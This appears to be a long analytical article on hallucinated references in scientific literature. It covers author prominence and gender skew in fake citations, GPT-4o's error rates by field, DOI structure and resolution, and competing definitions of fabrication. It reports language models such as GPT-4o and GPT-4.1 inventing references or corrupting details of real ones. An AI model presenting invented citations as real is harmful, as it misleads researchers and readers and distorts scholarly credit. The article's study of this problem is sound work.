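Among the names that did match, the authors on hallucinated references had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those on ordinary references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. Zhao and colleagues report this as a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies that about 91% had male names, compared with about 84% on ordinary references. They call the gender result "suggestive".

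Zhao and colleagues' method of identifying authors may exaggerate how much more the scientists named in hallucinated references have published than those named in ordinary ones. An ordinary reference leads to a real paper, usually close in subject to the paper that cites it, so its author counts as identified even without other publications. A hallucinated reference has no such paper, so its supposed author can be matched only through other work. Someone with 80 papers is more likely to have written one on the right subject than someone with two, so prolific authors would be overrepresented even if chatbots picked names from the field at random. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter and looser limits on how close in subject a paper had to be, and the results were similar. This suggests that the choice of limit matters little, but the two groups are still matched differently.

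Shared names could have a similar effect. If a chatbot invents an author with a very common name, the search may combine several real people in the same field into one apparently prolific researcher. The subject check reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

On arXiv, last authors on papers with hallucinated references had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers. The comparison controlled for month, subfield and bibliography length, but not for experience. Newcomers may know mainly the famous names in their field and mention those names when they ask a chatbot for sources.

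Prominence could explain some of the gender difference. If the most-cited people in a field are mostly men, a preference for well-known names will produce more male names even without a separate preference for men. Zhao and colleagues analysed gender and prominence separately, so their figures can't show how much of the male skew would remain among equally prominent authors. They also used software to infer gender from first names, and classed a name as male if its estimated probability of being female was below one half.

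Human authors already favour men in their citations. In computer science, according to *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026), conference papers by women received 11.5% fewer citations than expected, and journal papers by women 3.8% fewer. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) found that, across many fields, only authors with clearly masculine first names received more citations than their number of publications would predict. Language models learn from text that contains this imbalance. But the ordinary references in the comparison contain it too, so it cannot by itself explain why the hallucinated ones name a higher proportion of men.

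Other evidence suggests that models add a gender bias of their own. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models chose from lists of candidate references. The models favoured male authors, and also whichever gender was more common on the list. Instructions meant to prevent this made little difference. A male skew in made-up references is therefore plausible, although its size is uncertain.

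The author lists were also structured unusually. In many sciences the most senior researcher comes last, as Weisz does in the Schleider fake. In the hallucinated references on arXiv, the last author was the more established one less often, by 12 percentage points, and the teams were smaller. These differences suggest that models often reproduce a field's names without its customs about who works with whom and in what order they are listed. A preference for famous names would not obviously produce either difference.

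Only about 0.39% of references on arXiv in August 2025 were hallucinated, so they can't shift much credit alone. The real references in the same papers may matter more. Zhao and colleagues found that these also leaned towards productive and highly cited authors, and they suspect that chatbots recommended many of them. The citing authors' inexperience could again partly explain this pattern. But if Zhao and colleagues are right, most of the credit that chatbots redirect goes to prominent researchers for papers they really wrote, and checks for fake references won't detect it.

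## Journals, page numbers, DOIs and links

Besides the authors and title, a reference shows where to find the work. The volume, issue and page numbers locate it in a journal, and a DOI or link leads to a page online. Few readers know these details by heart, so a wrong number goes unnoticed if it resembles the journal's other numbers.

### Volume, issue and pages

The numbers in a journal reference depend on one another, as the year and volume do in the fake Schleider reference. *The Lancet* publishes two volumes a year but doesn't restart its issue numbers, which is why the letter by Topaz and colleagues is in issue 10541 of volume 407. Many journals number their pages continuously through a volume, so later issues have higher page numbers. For example, the sixth issue of *Diabetes* in 2017, which contains the fat-cell paper by Guénantin's team, had reached page 1470.

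Three apparently non-existent articles that Morley found in published bibliographies follow the same rule.

| Subject of the fake article | Journal and year | Volume and issue | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing loss in kidney disease | Journal of Nephrology, 2022 | 35(1) | 11–21 |
| Corporate reputation | Journal of Strategic Marketing, 2022 | 30(2) | 101–120 |
| Thyroid nodules | Cancer Cytopathology, 2020 | 128(12) | 848–856 |

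Three references are too few to prove much, but none of them has an odd combination, such as page 848 in a first issue. The fake Holder reference also fits its journal's format. It has a single number, 2389, instead of a page range, and *Nature Communications* numbers its articles rather than its pages.

A model has far more chances to learn details shared by many references than details specific to one article. Every reference to a 2022 article in the *Journal of Nephrology* gives the volume as 35, but an article's first page number appears only in references to that article, and the training text may contain few of those. An article that doesn't exist has no correct page number, but the reference format still requires one, so the model makes one up.

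Numbers can also agree with one another and still be wrong. If a model gives the wrong year for an article, the volume that matches that year will usually be wrong too. Naming the wrong journal does more damage. An article in a Sage journal cites a real paper by Kramer and Boelk on conflict among families enrolled in hospice, but places it in the *Journal of Social Work in End-of-Life & Palliative Care*, volume 11, issue 1, pages 5–22. Morley notes that it appeared in the *Journal of Pain and Symptom Management*. The mistake is easy to overlook because the social-work journal is a likely place to publish such a paper. A reader who opens the cited issue won't find the paper and may wrongly conclude that it doesn't exist.

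### Which details GPT-4o got wrong

Linardon and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o got each part of a reference wrong. In June 2025 they asked it for six literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders. One review of each disorder was a general overview and the other covered digital treatments. Every prompt asked for about 2,000 words and at least 20 peer-reviewed sources, and each was run in a new session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The reviews ran to only 1,096 to 1,326 words, and one had just 17 references. Together they contained 176 references, 165 of them to journal articles.

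The researchers looked for each reference in Google Scholar. If that failed, they tried Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat (a library catalogue), and finally checked the journal issue in which the article should have appeared. They found no source for 35 of the 176 references (19.9%). The rate was lowest for depression, the best known of the three disorders. Of the 141 references that led to real works, 77 were correct in every detail and 64 had at least one error.

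The article's discussion section swaps those last two numbers, and its abstract may repeat the mistake. The abstract puts the share of fabricated or inaccurate references at nearly two thirds, which matches the swapped count, but the results table gives 99 out of 176, or 56%.

These are the error rates for the 141 real works, from lowest to highest:

| Part of the reference | Wrong | Error rate |
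|---|---|---|
| Author list | 21 of 141 | 14.9% |
| Journal | 20 of 132 | 15.2% |
| Title | 22 of 141 | 15.6% |
| Year | 33 of 141 | 23.4% |
| Issue | 36 of 129 | 27.9% |
| Pages | 39 of 131 | 29.8% |
| Volume | 39 of 130 | 30.0% |
| DOI | 51 of 135 | 37.8% |

The totals vary because the researchers left out details that a reference lacked, such as the volume number of a book.

GPT-4o got the words in references right more often than the numbers. Part of this gap arises because Linardon and colleagues counted references with badly wrong titles or author lists as fabricated rather than real. But other studies found a similar pattern. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), titles are generally the most accurate part of a reference and DOIs the least, and volume, issue and page numbers are often wrong. In its own test, which gave models search tools,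 80.6% of titles and 75.5% of DOIs were correct.

GPT-4o also tended to get a reference either entirely right or wrong in several parts. The table adds up to 261 errors in 64 references, or about four each. If each part had gone wrong independently at these rates, only about one reference in ten would have been free of errors, but more than half were. A wrong page number is therefore a good reason to check the rest of the reference.

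Naming the wrong journal can also make the volume and page numbers wrong, but that doesn't account for all of these errors. Only 20 references named the wrong journal, so at least 19 of the 39 wrong volume numbers appeared with the correct journal.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the experiment used one model and one answer per prompt. The same prompts might produce different references on another day.

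GPT-4o supplied a DOI for 33 of the 35 fabricated references. Twelve of those DOIs led nowhere, including the one for the fake Schleider review. The other 21 opened real articles on unrelated subjects. The way publishers construct DOIs helps explain why almost two-thirds of the made-up ones led to real articles.

### The parts of a DOI

The prefix of a DOI consists of "10", a full stop and a number for the organisation that registered it, such as 1146 for the publisher Annual Reviews. The publisher can choose almost anything for the suffix. The DOI Foundation sets no limit on its length and requires only that no two works under the same prefix share a suffix.

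Publishers have developed their own styles, as these five DOIs show. The third and fourth come from faulty references in published articles.

| DOI | Where it appears | What the suffix seems to contain |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1016/S0140-6736(26)00603-3 | The Lancet letter by Topaz and colleagues | The journal's serial number, the year and an article number |
| 10.2337/db16-1107 | The fat-cell paper in *Diabetes* | Letters for the journal, a year and a number |
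| 10.1007/s00784-021-04263-4 | A reference to a dental trial | A journal number, a year and an article number |
| 10.1002/cncy.22335 | The thyroid reference | Letters for *Cancer Cytopathology* and a number |
| 10.5438/9te8-5h68 | An example from DataCite, an organisation that registers DOIs | Nothing, because the characters are random |

Crossref, which registers DOIs, would prefer all suffixes to be meaningless. Its guide *Constructing your DOIs* advises publishers to leave out journal initials, dates and page numbers, because these may turn out to be wrong and nobody can correct a DOI once it exists. It also warns against sequential numbering, which can lead people and software to predict unregistered DOIs.

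Even a DOI that Crossref gives as a model of good practice can follow a recognizable pattern. Crossref describes 10.3390/s18020479 as containing no obvious information, but the prefix 10.3390 belongs to the publisher MDPI, whose DOIs usually combine a journal abbreviation with the volume, issue and article number. Read this way, the example stands for *Sensors*, volume 18, issue 2, article 479. Anyone who knows this pattern can write a convincing DOI for a *Sensors* article, whether or not the article exists.

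Knowing a publisher's style is not always enough to work out a DOI. The fat-cell paper appeared in 2017, but its DOI contains 16, perhaps because the authors submitted it in 2016. The last four digits, 1107, have no connection with the volume, issue or pages. A model that has learned the style of *Diabetes* could easily produce "db" and a plausible year, but it would need to have learned this particular DOI to get the rest right.

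The format of a DOI does little to reveal that it was made up. A modern ISBN, the number on the back of a book, ends in a check digit calculated from the other twelve, so nine out of ten random numbers fail the check. The DOI Foundation deliberately left check digits out of its system, although publishers may add them to their DOI suffixes.

Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025) explains that the number after "10." in a DOI's prefix must have four or five digits and be greater than 999, so a code starting with 10.123 or 100.1234 cannot be a DOI. These rules help against companies that sell imitation DOIs to journals, but not with the faulty DOIs in the table or the one on the Schleider reference, which all have the prefixes of real publishers.

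### What happens when a reader follows a DOI

A DOI link takes the reader's browser to a server that looks up the code. If the code has a record, the server redirects the browser to the web address stored in it. Otherwise it shows an error page headed "DOI Name Not Found", according to the DOI Foundation's *DOI Resolution Documentation*. The server doesn't use the title or authors given in the bibliography, so the link works even if they don't match the article it opens.

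A genuine DOI can fail too. Crossref describes publishers that print DOIs on their articles but never register them, sometimes because their software assigns the codes automatically without sending them to Crossref. Unpaid fees can also delay registration. Other DOIs are registered with an outdated web address and lead to an error message, a blank page or a gambling site. Morley also attributes failures to typing errors and mistakes by software that extracts text from documents.

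Occasionally a false DOI appears to work when clicked. A link can display a made-up DOI but go straight to an article's web page without looking up the DOI. Crossref has come across publishers doing this. Copying the displayed DOI into a browser, instead of clicking the link, shows that the DOI doesn't work.

### Why a made-up code can open a real paper

A paper at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics cites "Subsampling for skill improvement in large language models", by "Y. Zhang and Others", as a preprint with the arXiv number 2402.12345. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) point out in *HalluCitation Matters* that the number belongs to a different paper. It leads to Hohloch's *Homoclinic Floer homology via direct limits* (2024), a work of pure mathematics.

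arXiv assigns its numbers in order, not at random, so this is not a remarkable accident. The first four digits are the year and month, here February 2024, and the other five count the papers from 00001 upwards, so this number belongs to the 12,345th paper of that month. arXiv's list of statistics papers, *Authors and titles for February 2024*, includes one numbered 19346, so the count reached at least 19,346. Hohloch's paper is dated 20 February, about two thirds of the way through the month, and 12,345 is about two thirds of 19,346.

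Someone who picked five digits at random would therefore hit a real paper about one time in five. A model that imitates genuine numbers would do so far more often, because every genuine number from that month lies in the range already in use. The digits 12345 look like a placeholder, which a person could have typed as easily as a chatbot. They were bound to match a real paper because they fall within that range.

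arXiv also turns each of these numbers into a DOI by putting a fixed prefix and the word "arXiv" in front of it. A made-up DOI in that form is just as likely to work.

Other links can open the wrong article in the right journal. Sakai and colleagues found a reference to a nonexistent article, "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback", supposedly published in 2022 on pages 1–15 of volume 10 of the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. Its link opens an article from the same journal and year about processing text without first dividing it into words or word fragments. A reader who checked only the journal's name and the year on that page would find nothing wrong.

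Random codes are much harder to match by accident. DataCite's *DOI Basics* recommends suffixes of eight random characters, drawn from the ten digits and the alphabet without i, l and o, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations. If an organisation had registered a million works under one prefix, a random guess would match one of them about once in 1.4 million attempts. The two six-digit numbers in an Annual Reviews DOI also leave most combinations unused, which helps explain why the Schleider DOI led nowhere.

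Sequential numbering probably explains some of the 21 unrelated articles in the GPT-4o experiment, but the model may also have reproduced DOIs from its training text and attached them to the wrong references. Linardon and colleagues did not report which happened. The format of each DOI would help distinguish the two, because the model could plausibly guess a working DOI where a journal numbers its articles in order, but a working DOI with a long random suffix almost certainly came from a real source.

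Made-up DOIs do not always lead to real works this often. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to reconstruct the database records of 50 real publications. The model left the DOI blank for 38 of them, which at least misleads nobody, and gave wrong DOIs for the other 12. Eight of those led nowhere. Four, or a third, led to other works, compared with almost two thirds in the GPT-4o experiment, although with only 12 DOIs the difference could be chance.

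### A working DOI without a paper, and a paper without a working DOI

The thyroid reference, which appeared in an article published by Elsevier, attributes "Thyroid nodules with suspicious ultrasound features" to Zhang, Zhang, Fu, Lv and Tang. The subtitle is about how doctors sample such nodules with a fine needle. Morley found no such article, but the DOI, 10.1002/cncy.22335, works and opens a different one. The letters "cncy" suggest that it too is from *Cancer Cytopathology*. If that journal numbers its articles roughly in order, almost any number of the right size would have worked.

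An article in a Wiley dental journal cites a real trial by Miranda, Hoeppner, Garbelini and others, who tested whether LED light reduces the tooth sensitivity that bleaching causes. The trial appeared in *Clinical Oral Investigations* in 2022, but Morley found that the DOI in the reference, 10.1007/s00784-021-04263-4, is invalid. The 021 in the DOI, for 2021, isn't necessarily the mistake, because journals often assign a DOI before an article has a volume and page numbers. The last digit may be a check digit that the publisher adds. If so, one wrong digit elsewhere would be enough to make the DOI invalid.

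Either a person or a chatbot could plausibly have got the dental DOI wrong, and nobody has established which. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science, a research-technology company, told Naddaf and Quill that AI makes up DOIs for genuine references as well as fabricated ones. Authors who ask a chatbot only to format their bibliography may not notice that it has changed some of the DOIs.

DOIs that fail and DOIs that lead to the wrong work are often counted together. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for reference-checking software, calls both "identifier fabrication". Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist who screens references in Crossref's records, has found more than 500 papers with DOIs that do not resolve or do not match. According to Naddaf and Quill, he checked them by hand and reported them on PubPeer. This is strong evidence of careless bibliographies, but it does not mean that 500 papers cite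 works that don't exist, because a paper like the dental one would be counted too.

### What a working DOI establishes

A DOI that resolves has been registered with a web address, but the work at that address may not be the one listed in the bibliography.

In the GPT-4o experiment, the model supplied 168 DOIs across real and fabricated references, and exactly half of them were wrong. Software that checked only whether each DOI resolved would have accepted 21 of the 33 on fabricated references. Linardon and colleagues did not report how many of the 51 wrong DOIs on real papers resolved, so the share of all working DOIs that led to the cited work could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That share should be much higher in published bibliographies, where most references are genuine.

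A faulty DOI is no better as proof of fabrication. Of the 84 wrong DOIs, 51 were on references to real papers. The Lancet audit used a stricter test, which counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifier belonged to a different work. That test would have caught at most 21 of GPT-4o's 35 fabrications, because the other 14 had a dead DOI or none.

Morley calls a valid DOI "necessary" but "not sufficient". It is necessary only in that an invalid DOI is an error in the reference. The cited work may still exist, as the dental trial does, and many older articles and books have never had a DOI.

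The useful check is whether the title and authors on the linked page match those in the bibliography. If they match, the work is at least on record. But Crossref stresses that a DOI doesn't indicate a work's value or accuracy, and the fake papers on Zenodo have working DOIs. If the details don't match, the reference is wrong, but the reader still has to search for the title to find out whether the work exists.

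## Total inventions, blends and damaged references to real papers

One wrong detail rarely makes a reference fake, because the other details still lead to the cited work. When the authors, title and journal are all wrong, whether the reference is a garbled version of a real one or an invention is a matter of judgement, and researchers differ on where the boundary lies.

*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), a test of how well chatbots find medical studies, uses "hallucination" for three problems: a reference to a real publication with wrong details, a reference that leads to no real publication, and a finding that a chatbot attributes to a study that did not report it. In the test, 232 references had wrong details and 23 led to no publication. Counting both groups as hallucinations gives a total eleven times as high as counting only the untraceable references.

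### Ansari's five types

The most detailed attempt to classify whole references is Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). It sorts 100 faulty references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, into five types.

| Type | Definition | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Invented authors, title, place of publication and identifiers | "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", by John Smith and Jane Doe, with a fake DOI | 66 |
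| Partial attribute corruption | A mixture of real and invented details | "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", under the names of nine people who wrote a different paper together that year | 27 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working DOI, arXiv number or link that belongs to another paper | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", with an arXiv number that opens a paper by other people | 4 |
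| Placeholder hallucination | Template text that nobody filled in | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" | 2 |
| Semantic hallucination | A title that suits the field but belongs to no real work | "Progress in mechanistic interpretability", credited to a Nanda, probably a researcher who wrote similar articles | 1 |

The references come from a list by GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and fake citations. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues published the list in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. Each reference has a short note on what is wrong with it, so readers can compare the list with Ansari's results.

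Ansari gave every reference two codes, a primary one for the most obvious fault and a secondary one for another. The types overlap a great deal. An invented article has an invented title, so it also counts as a semantic hallucination if the title suits the field. Ansari used that type only once as a primary code but 63 times as a secondary one, including for 50 of the 66 references coded as total fabrications.

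Ansari calls it a critical finding that all 100 references had more than one kind of fault, but this follows largely from the procedure, which gave every reference a secondary code. If one counts wrong details instead of codes, there are exceptions. For example, one reference is to a real preprint, "Expectation maximization pseudo labels", and GPTZero noted only that all the listed authors are wrong. Still, according to most of the notes, neither the title nor the authors match a real paper, so the references usually have faults in several places. GPT-4o's errors also clustered within references.

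Some of the counts don't fit the definitions. A total fabrication should have an invented place of publication, but in its notes GPTZero describes only two references that way. The Smith and Doe reference names a real engineering journal. In practice, the type seems to cover any reference whose authors and title don't match any real paper.

The count for identifier hijacking is harder to explain. Ansari applied this code 33 times, 4 times as the primary code and 29 times as the secondary one, but only 22 of the 100 references have a complete DOI, arXiv number or web address. GPTZero noted that 13 of those 22 lead to a different paper. Ansari may also have counted volume and page numbers that belong to another article, but the code's definition doesn't mention those.

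Partial attribute corruption includes both blends of several papers and damaged references to a single real paper. One reference in the list is a blend that takes most of its authors from one paper on neural networks, its title from a second and its arXiv number from a third, so no single paper is the obvious original. Another cites a real paper on testing the reasoning of language models, but omits two authors, adds another person and names the wrong conference. A reader can still find that paper by its title. Both references would count towards the 27%, so that figure does not show how many of the references a reader could trace.

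### How GPTZero's selection affects the percentages

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Its software searched for each reference online and flagged those it could not find or could match only in part. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that a member of the company's machine-learning team then checked every flagged reference by hand. GPTZero reported finding hundreds of hallucinated references but published 100, without explaining how it chose them. GPTZero and Ansari both put the number of affected papers at 53, but the published list names only 51. Four of these papers account for 28 of the references, and one has 13.

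GPTZero was looking for errors that are common in AI output and rare in human writing. It left out spelling mistakes, dead links, missing details and other errors a person might plausibly make, which excluded many lightly damaged references to real papers. Total fabrications made up 66% of the references GPTZero published, but they almost certainly make up a smaller share of all faulty references in NeurIPS papers.

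In the GPT-4o experiment, which counted slips as small as a wrong issue number, fabrications made up about a third of the faulty references, rather than two thirds. GPTZero would have ignored such small slips. Ansari concludes from the NeurIPS list that language models "default to invention, not corruption", but the list can't establish this because it leaves out most small corruptions.

The line between human and AI errors is also uncertain. Shmatko and colleagues include dropped authors among the signs of AI use, but in their table of examples they class a reference with a missing author as merely flawed.

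GPTZero has a commercial reason to publish striking cases. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* notes that the company used the analysis to promote its citation checker. GPTZero's chief executive also told Goldman that another large AI conference, ICLR, had hired the company to screen submissions. This commercial interest is a reason to distrust the list as a sample, but the listed references are still faulty, and anyone can look them up.

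One reference credits Mehdi Azabou and others with "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation", but its arXiv number opens an unrelated paper. Ansari presents it as a total fabrication with a hijacked identifier. However, the researchers who cited it told GPTZero that something had gone wrong when the reference was generated, and that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real 2021 preprint with Azabou as its first author.

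According to the authors, this was a damaged reference to a real paper, although a reader could hardly have guessed which one. In its statement to Goldman, the NeurIPS board similarly suggested that authors may give a language model a partial description of a paper and ask it for a formatted reference. Other apparent inventions on the list may have started this way. According to the notes, 12 references have the title of a real paper, and for about 18 more there is a real paper that has a similar title or may be the one intended.

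Ansari also proposes a category called "contamination inheritance", for fakes that a model learned from its training text. The only evidence is one reference to a nonexistent 2022 paper, "Neuralrgb-d", that appears in both a NeurIPS paper and an earlier preprint. These are almost certainly two versions of the same paper, since both present NFL-BA, a method for mapping a scene with a moving camera and a nearby light. The authors probably carried the reference over from their own draft, so a model need not have learned it.

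Ansari acknowledges that total fabrication and partial corruption can be hard to tell apart, and that the percentages may not hold for other fields. Ansari also classified all the references alone, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

### Five rules and three references

Most studies need only a rule for deciding which references count as fake, so they don't sort them into types. Three examples show how much the rules differ.

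The thyroid reference is a total invention, because its title matches no known article and its DOI leads to a different article. The fat-cell reference is a blend, because it credits Gofflot and others with a paper by Guénantin's team. A hypothetical damaged reference could give the correct authors, journal, volume, pages and DOI for the Lancet letter by Topaz and colleagues, but the wrong title, "Invented references: a check of 2.5 million medical articles".

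The table applies each rule as if the study had covered the right field and period.

| Study | A reference is fake if | Thyroid (invented) | Gofflot (blended) | Lancet letter (reworded title) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linardon and colleagues | No real work closely matches both its title and its authors | Fake | Fake | Probably real, with an error |
| Sakai and colleagues | No matching paper exists, or a similar one exists but at least two key details are wrong | Fake | Real | Real |
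| Bienz and colleagues | The title is not in the place cited | Fake | Real, but counted separately for wrong authors | Fake ("rephrased title") |
| Lancet audit | The identifier belongs to a work with different details, and the title is in no major database | Fake | Real | Fake by the letter of the rule |
| *CiteAudit* | No source matches all the essential details | Fake | Fake | Fake |

All five rules count the total invention as fake. Sakai and colleagues' rule counts only the invention, while *CiteAudit*'s rule counts all three references. Linardon's and Bienz's groups would each count the invention and one other, but they would differ on which. A bibliography with equal numbers of the three kinds could therefore have a fabrication rate of 33%, 67% or 100%, depending on the rule.

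Two of the verdicts on the reworded title are uncertain. Linardon and colleagues did not define a close match, but they accepted 22 references with errors in the title as real, so they would probably have accepted this one. The reworded title would fail the Lancet audit's database search. Practical Neurology, a news source for neurologists, reports that the audit classed a reference as a mere error if it matched a real publication but had the wrong identifier. The reworded reference instead has the correct identifier and a wrong title. Topaz's group also used AI to set aside harmless differences such as "informally abbreviated titles", according to Retraction Watch, but it is unclear whether that step would have set aside a complete rewording.

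A study's procedure can also be more lenient than its written rule. Before checking anything by hand, Sakai and colleagues compared each cited title with the titles in their databases and calculated a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character changes ÷ length of the longer title)

They looked further only at references that scored below 0.9 against every title on record. The real title of the Lancet letter has 67 characters, so a reference with about six characters changed would still pass. Shortening "biomedical" to "medical" removes only three characters, so a reference with that error alone would not be examined further.

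This step removed every reference with a real title, however wrong the rest was. One reference on GPTZero's list credits "Deepfm", a real paper on predicting clicks, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, and gives the conference and year of a different paper by those two. It is fake under Sakai and colleagues' written rule because the authors and conference are wrong. But their software would have accepted it because the title is real, so nobody would have checked it against the rule.

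*CiteAudit*'s rule is so strict that it could count references to real papers as hallucinations. Many papers exist in more than one version, and the year or place of publication can differ between them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* found both a preprint and a journal version for 112 of 250 papers on quantum computing. A reference that takes the year from one version and the journal from the other may not fully match either record, even though the paper is real and easy to find. Someone applying a strict rule has to decide whether such a reference counts as a hallucination.

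*Testing Our Foundations* deliberately used a stricter definition. A reference with missing authors or no journal counted as hallucinated only if it also contained demonstrably false details. Checkers also had to search repeatedly without finding a valid record.

### Why the rates are not directly comparable

Published estimates of how often language models hallucinate references range from 14% to 95%, according to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations*. Much of that range comes from differences in models and tasks. The studies also defined hallucination differently and checked different details, from three to more than seven per reference, so a 20% rate in one study may be worse than a 40% rate in another.

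Counts of published papers have the same problem, and they also differ in which references they examine. Sakai and colleagues checked only references that seemed to cite arXiv or the main computational-linguistics conferences. The Lancet audit left out references without an identifier.

Whether a rate counts papers or references matters even more. GPTZero's list covers about 1.1% of the NeurIPS papers it scanned. If the scanned papers had 40 references each, roughly the average in Sakai and colleagues' sample, the 100 listed references would be only 0.05% of the total. Converting one rate into the other requires a count of the fakes in each paper, which some studies don't have. Sakai and colleagues stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fake, so their results give only the share of papers with at least one.

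A fair comparison would require reclassifying the references from both studies under one rule. This is possible with GPTZero's list, which gives the references in full, but not with Nature's, which is unpublished. For example, the 12 references on GPTZero's list with real titles would probably pass the title search that Zhao and colleagues used, which would reduce the list from 100 to 88.

Comparisons within a study are safer, because each study applies the same rule every year. Zhao's, Sakai's and Bienz's groups and the Lancet audit all found a clear rise after chatbots came into wide use. Their rules can classify the same reference differently, so a quirk in any one definition is unlikely to explain the rise.

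## Why language models produce references like these

A language model without a search tool cannot look up publications. It writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by adding one likely piece after another, which is why the details of a fake reference fit together so well. Whether a reference's details are correct seems to depend largely on how often the real reference appeared in the training text.

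### One token at a time

The pieces are tokens: short words, parts of longer words, numbers and punctuation marks. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reference is the product of the probabilities at each step (the vertical bar means "given"):

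P(reference | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(last token | prompt, all earlier tokens)

GPT-4o's probabilities for the fake Schleider reference are not public, but the finished text suggests how each field could have led to the next.

| Field | Text | Why it is likely at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Schleider, Abel, Weisz | The subject is single-session interventions, and real references list these names in this order |
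| Year | 2022 | The researchers asked for sources preferably from the last ten years |
| Title | Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions | The first half suits Schleider, and the second half is close to a stock phrase |
| Journal | Annual Review of Clinical Psychology | The title sounds like a review article in psychology |
| Volume | 18 | No other volume goes with this journal and year |
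| Pages | 351–378 | Nothing so far settles the page numbers, but the length is normal |
| DOI | 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012 | The journal settles the first part, real DOIs from the same volume contain 081219, and nothing settles the last six digits |

A language model does not need a record of an article to generate a reference to it. A database search for a nonexistent article returns nothing, but a language model produces probabilities for the next token whether or not the article exists.

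The finished text also doesn't show how uncertain each step was. After this journal and year, the volume number "18" might have a probability of 95%. If 200 starting pages were equally likely, each would have a probability of only 0.5%, but the software would still print one of them, such as 351, and a reader couldn't tell that it was less certain than the volume number.

A model with perfect knowledge of the literature could write one token at a time and never make a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that people also produce one word at a time, and that any set of probabilities for whole texts can be expressed in this step-by-step form. In practice, writing this way can still cause errors because the software doesn't go back and change earlier tokens. Once the text credits a 2022 review to Schleider, Abel and Weisz, for example,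 nothing added afterward can make the reference true.

### Wrong years with matching volumes

Three faulty references from GPT-4.1 show how one wrong field can lead to another. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) lists them beside the real publications, all well-known machine learning papers.

| Subject of the paper | GPT-4.1's reference | Real publication |
|---|---|---|
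| Retrieval-augmented generation | 2023, Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics, volume 11 | 2020, Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems, volume 33 |
| Switch transformers | 2023, Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems, volume 36 | 2022, Journal of Machine Learning Research, volume 23 |
| Generative adversarial networks | 2023, Communications of the ACM, volume 66 | 2020, Communications of the ACM, volume 63 |

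All three years are wrong, but each volume number is correct for the year given. *Communications of the ACM*, for example, reached volume 63 in 2020 and volume 66 in 2023. If GPT-4.1 had recalled the real article's volume, it would have written 63. Instead it wrote 66, which fits the journal and year it had already written.

The third reference also has a wrong title, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Its second half is the subtitle of a real 2013 survey on another subject by Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues, and Bengio also co-wrote the paper on generative adversarial networks. Niimi suggests that records with similar titles and authors can merge, and compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which similar stored patterns can blend into one that matches none of them. Niimi offers this as an analogy, not as evidence of what happens inside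 GPT-4.1.

### Famous papers and obscure ones

Training adjusts a model to assign higher probability to its training text. If a reference appears in that text thousands of times, one continuation becomes much more probable than the others at every step, and the model reproduces the reference almost word for word. If the reference is rare, the probabilities come mostly from similar references, so the model reconstructs it instead. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique, it produced a reference that combined author names, half a title and a journal from different real works.

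Niimi then tested whether a model cites famous papers more accurately. He asked GPT-4.1, without search, to suggest five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct, 68 led to real papers but contained errors, and 17 matched no known paper. Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often a paper appears in GPT-4.1's training text, so Niimi used the paper's Google Scholar citation count as a substitute.

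Among the references to real papers, the more citations a paper had, the more closely GPT-4.1's version resembled the correct record. The correlation with the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. Niimi also fitted a curve, in which *c* is the number of citations and similarity runs from 0 to 1:

similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.360 − 0.523 × ln *c*))

The curve reaches its halfway point at about 90 citations. Niimi describes this as the point where GPT-4.1 begins to shift from inventing references to recalling them, and names a second threshold of 1,248 citations, above which recall is nearly perfect. The curve rises more gradually than the word "threshold" suggests. The formula gives 0.80 at 1,248 citations and 0.92 at 10,000. The real paper on retrieval-augmented generation had 12,218 citations, but GPT-4.1 still got its year, journal, volume and pages wrong.

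Another of Niimi's comparisons is partly circular. The more-cited half of the 100 references scored much better than the less-cited half, but invented papers have no citations, so they belong in the lower half. The published averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 invented papers were there. If all 17 were, then 12 of the 49 references in the upper half were fully correct, compared with 3 of the 34 real papers in the lower half. The difference is still clear, but smaller than in the original comparison.

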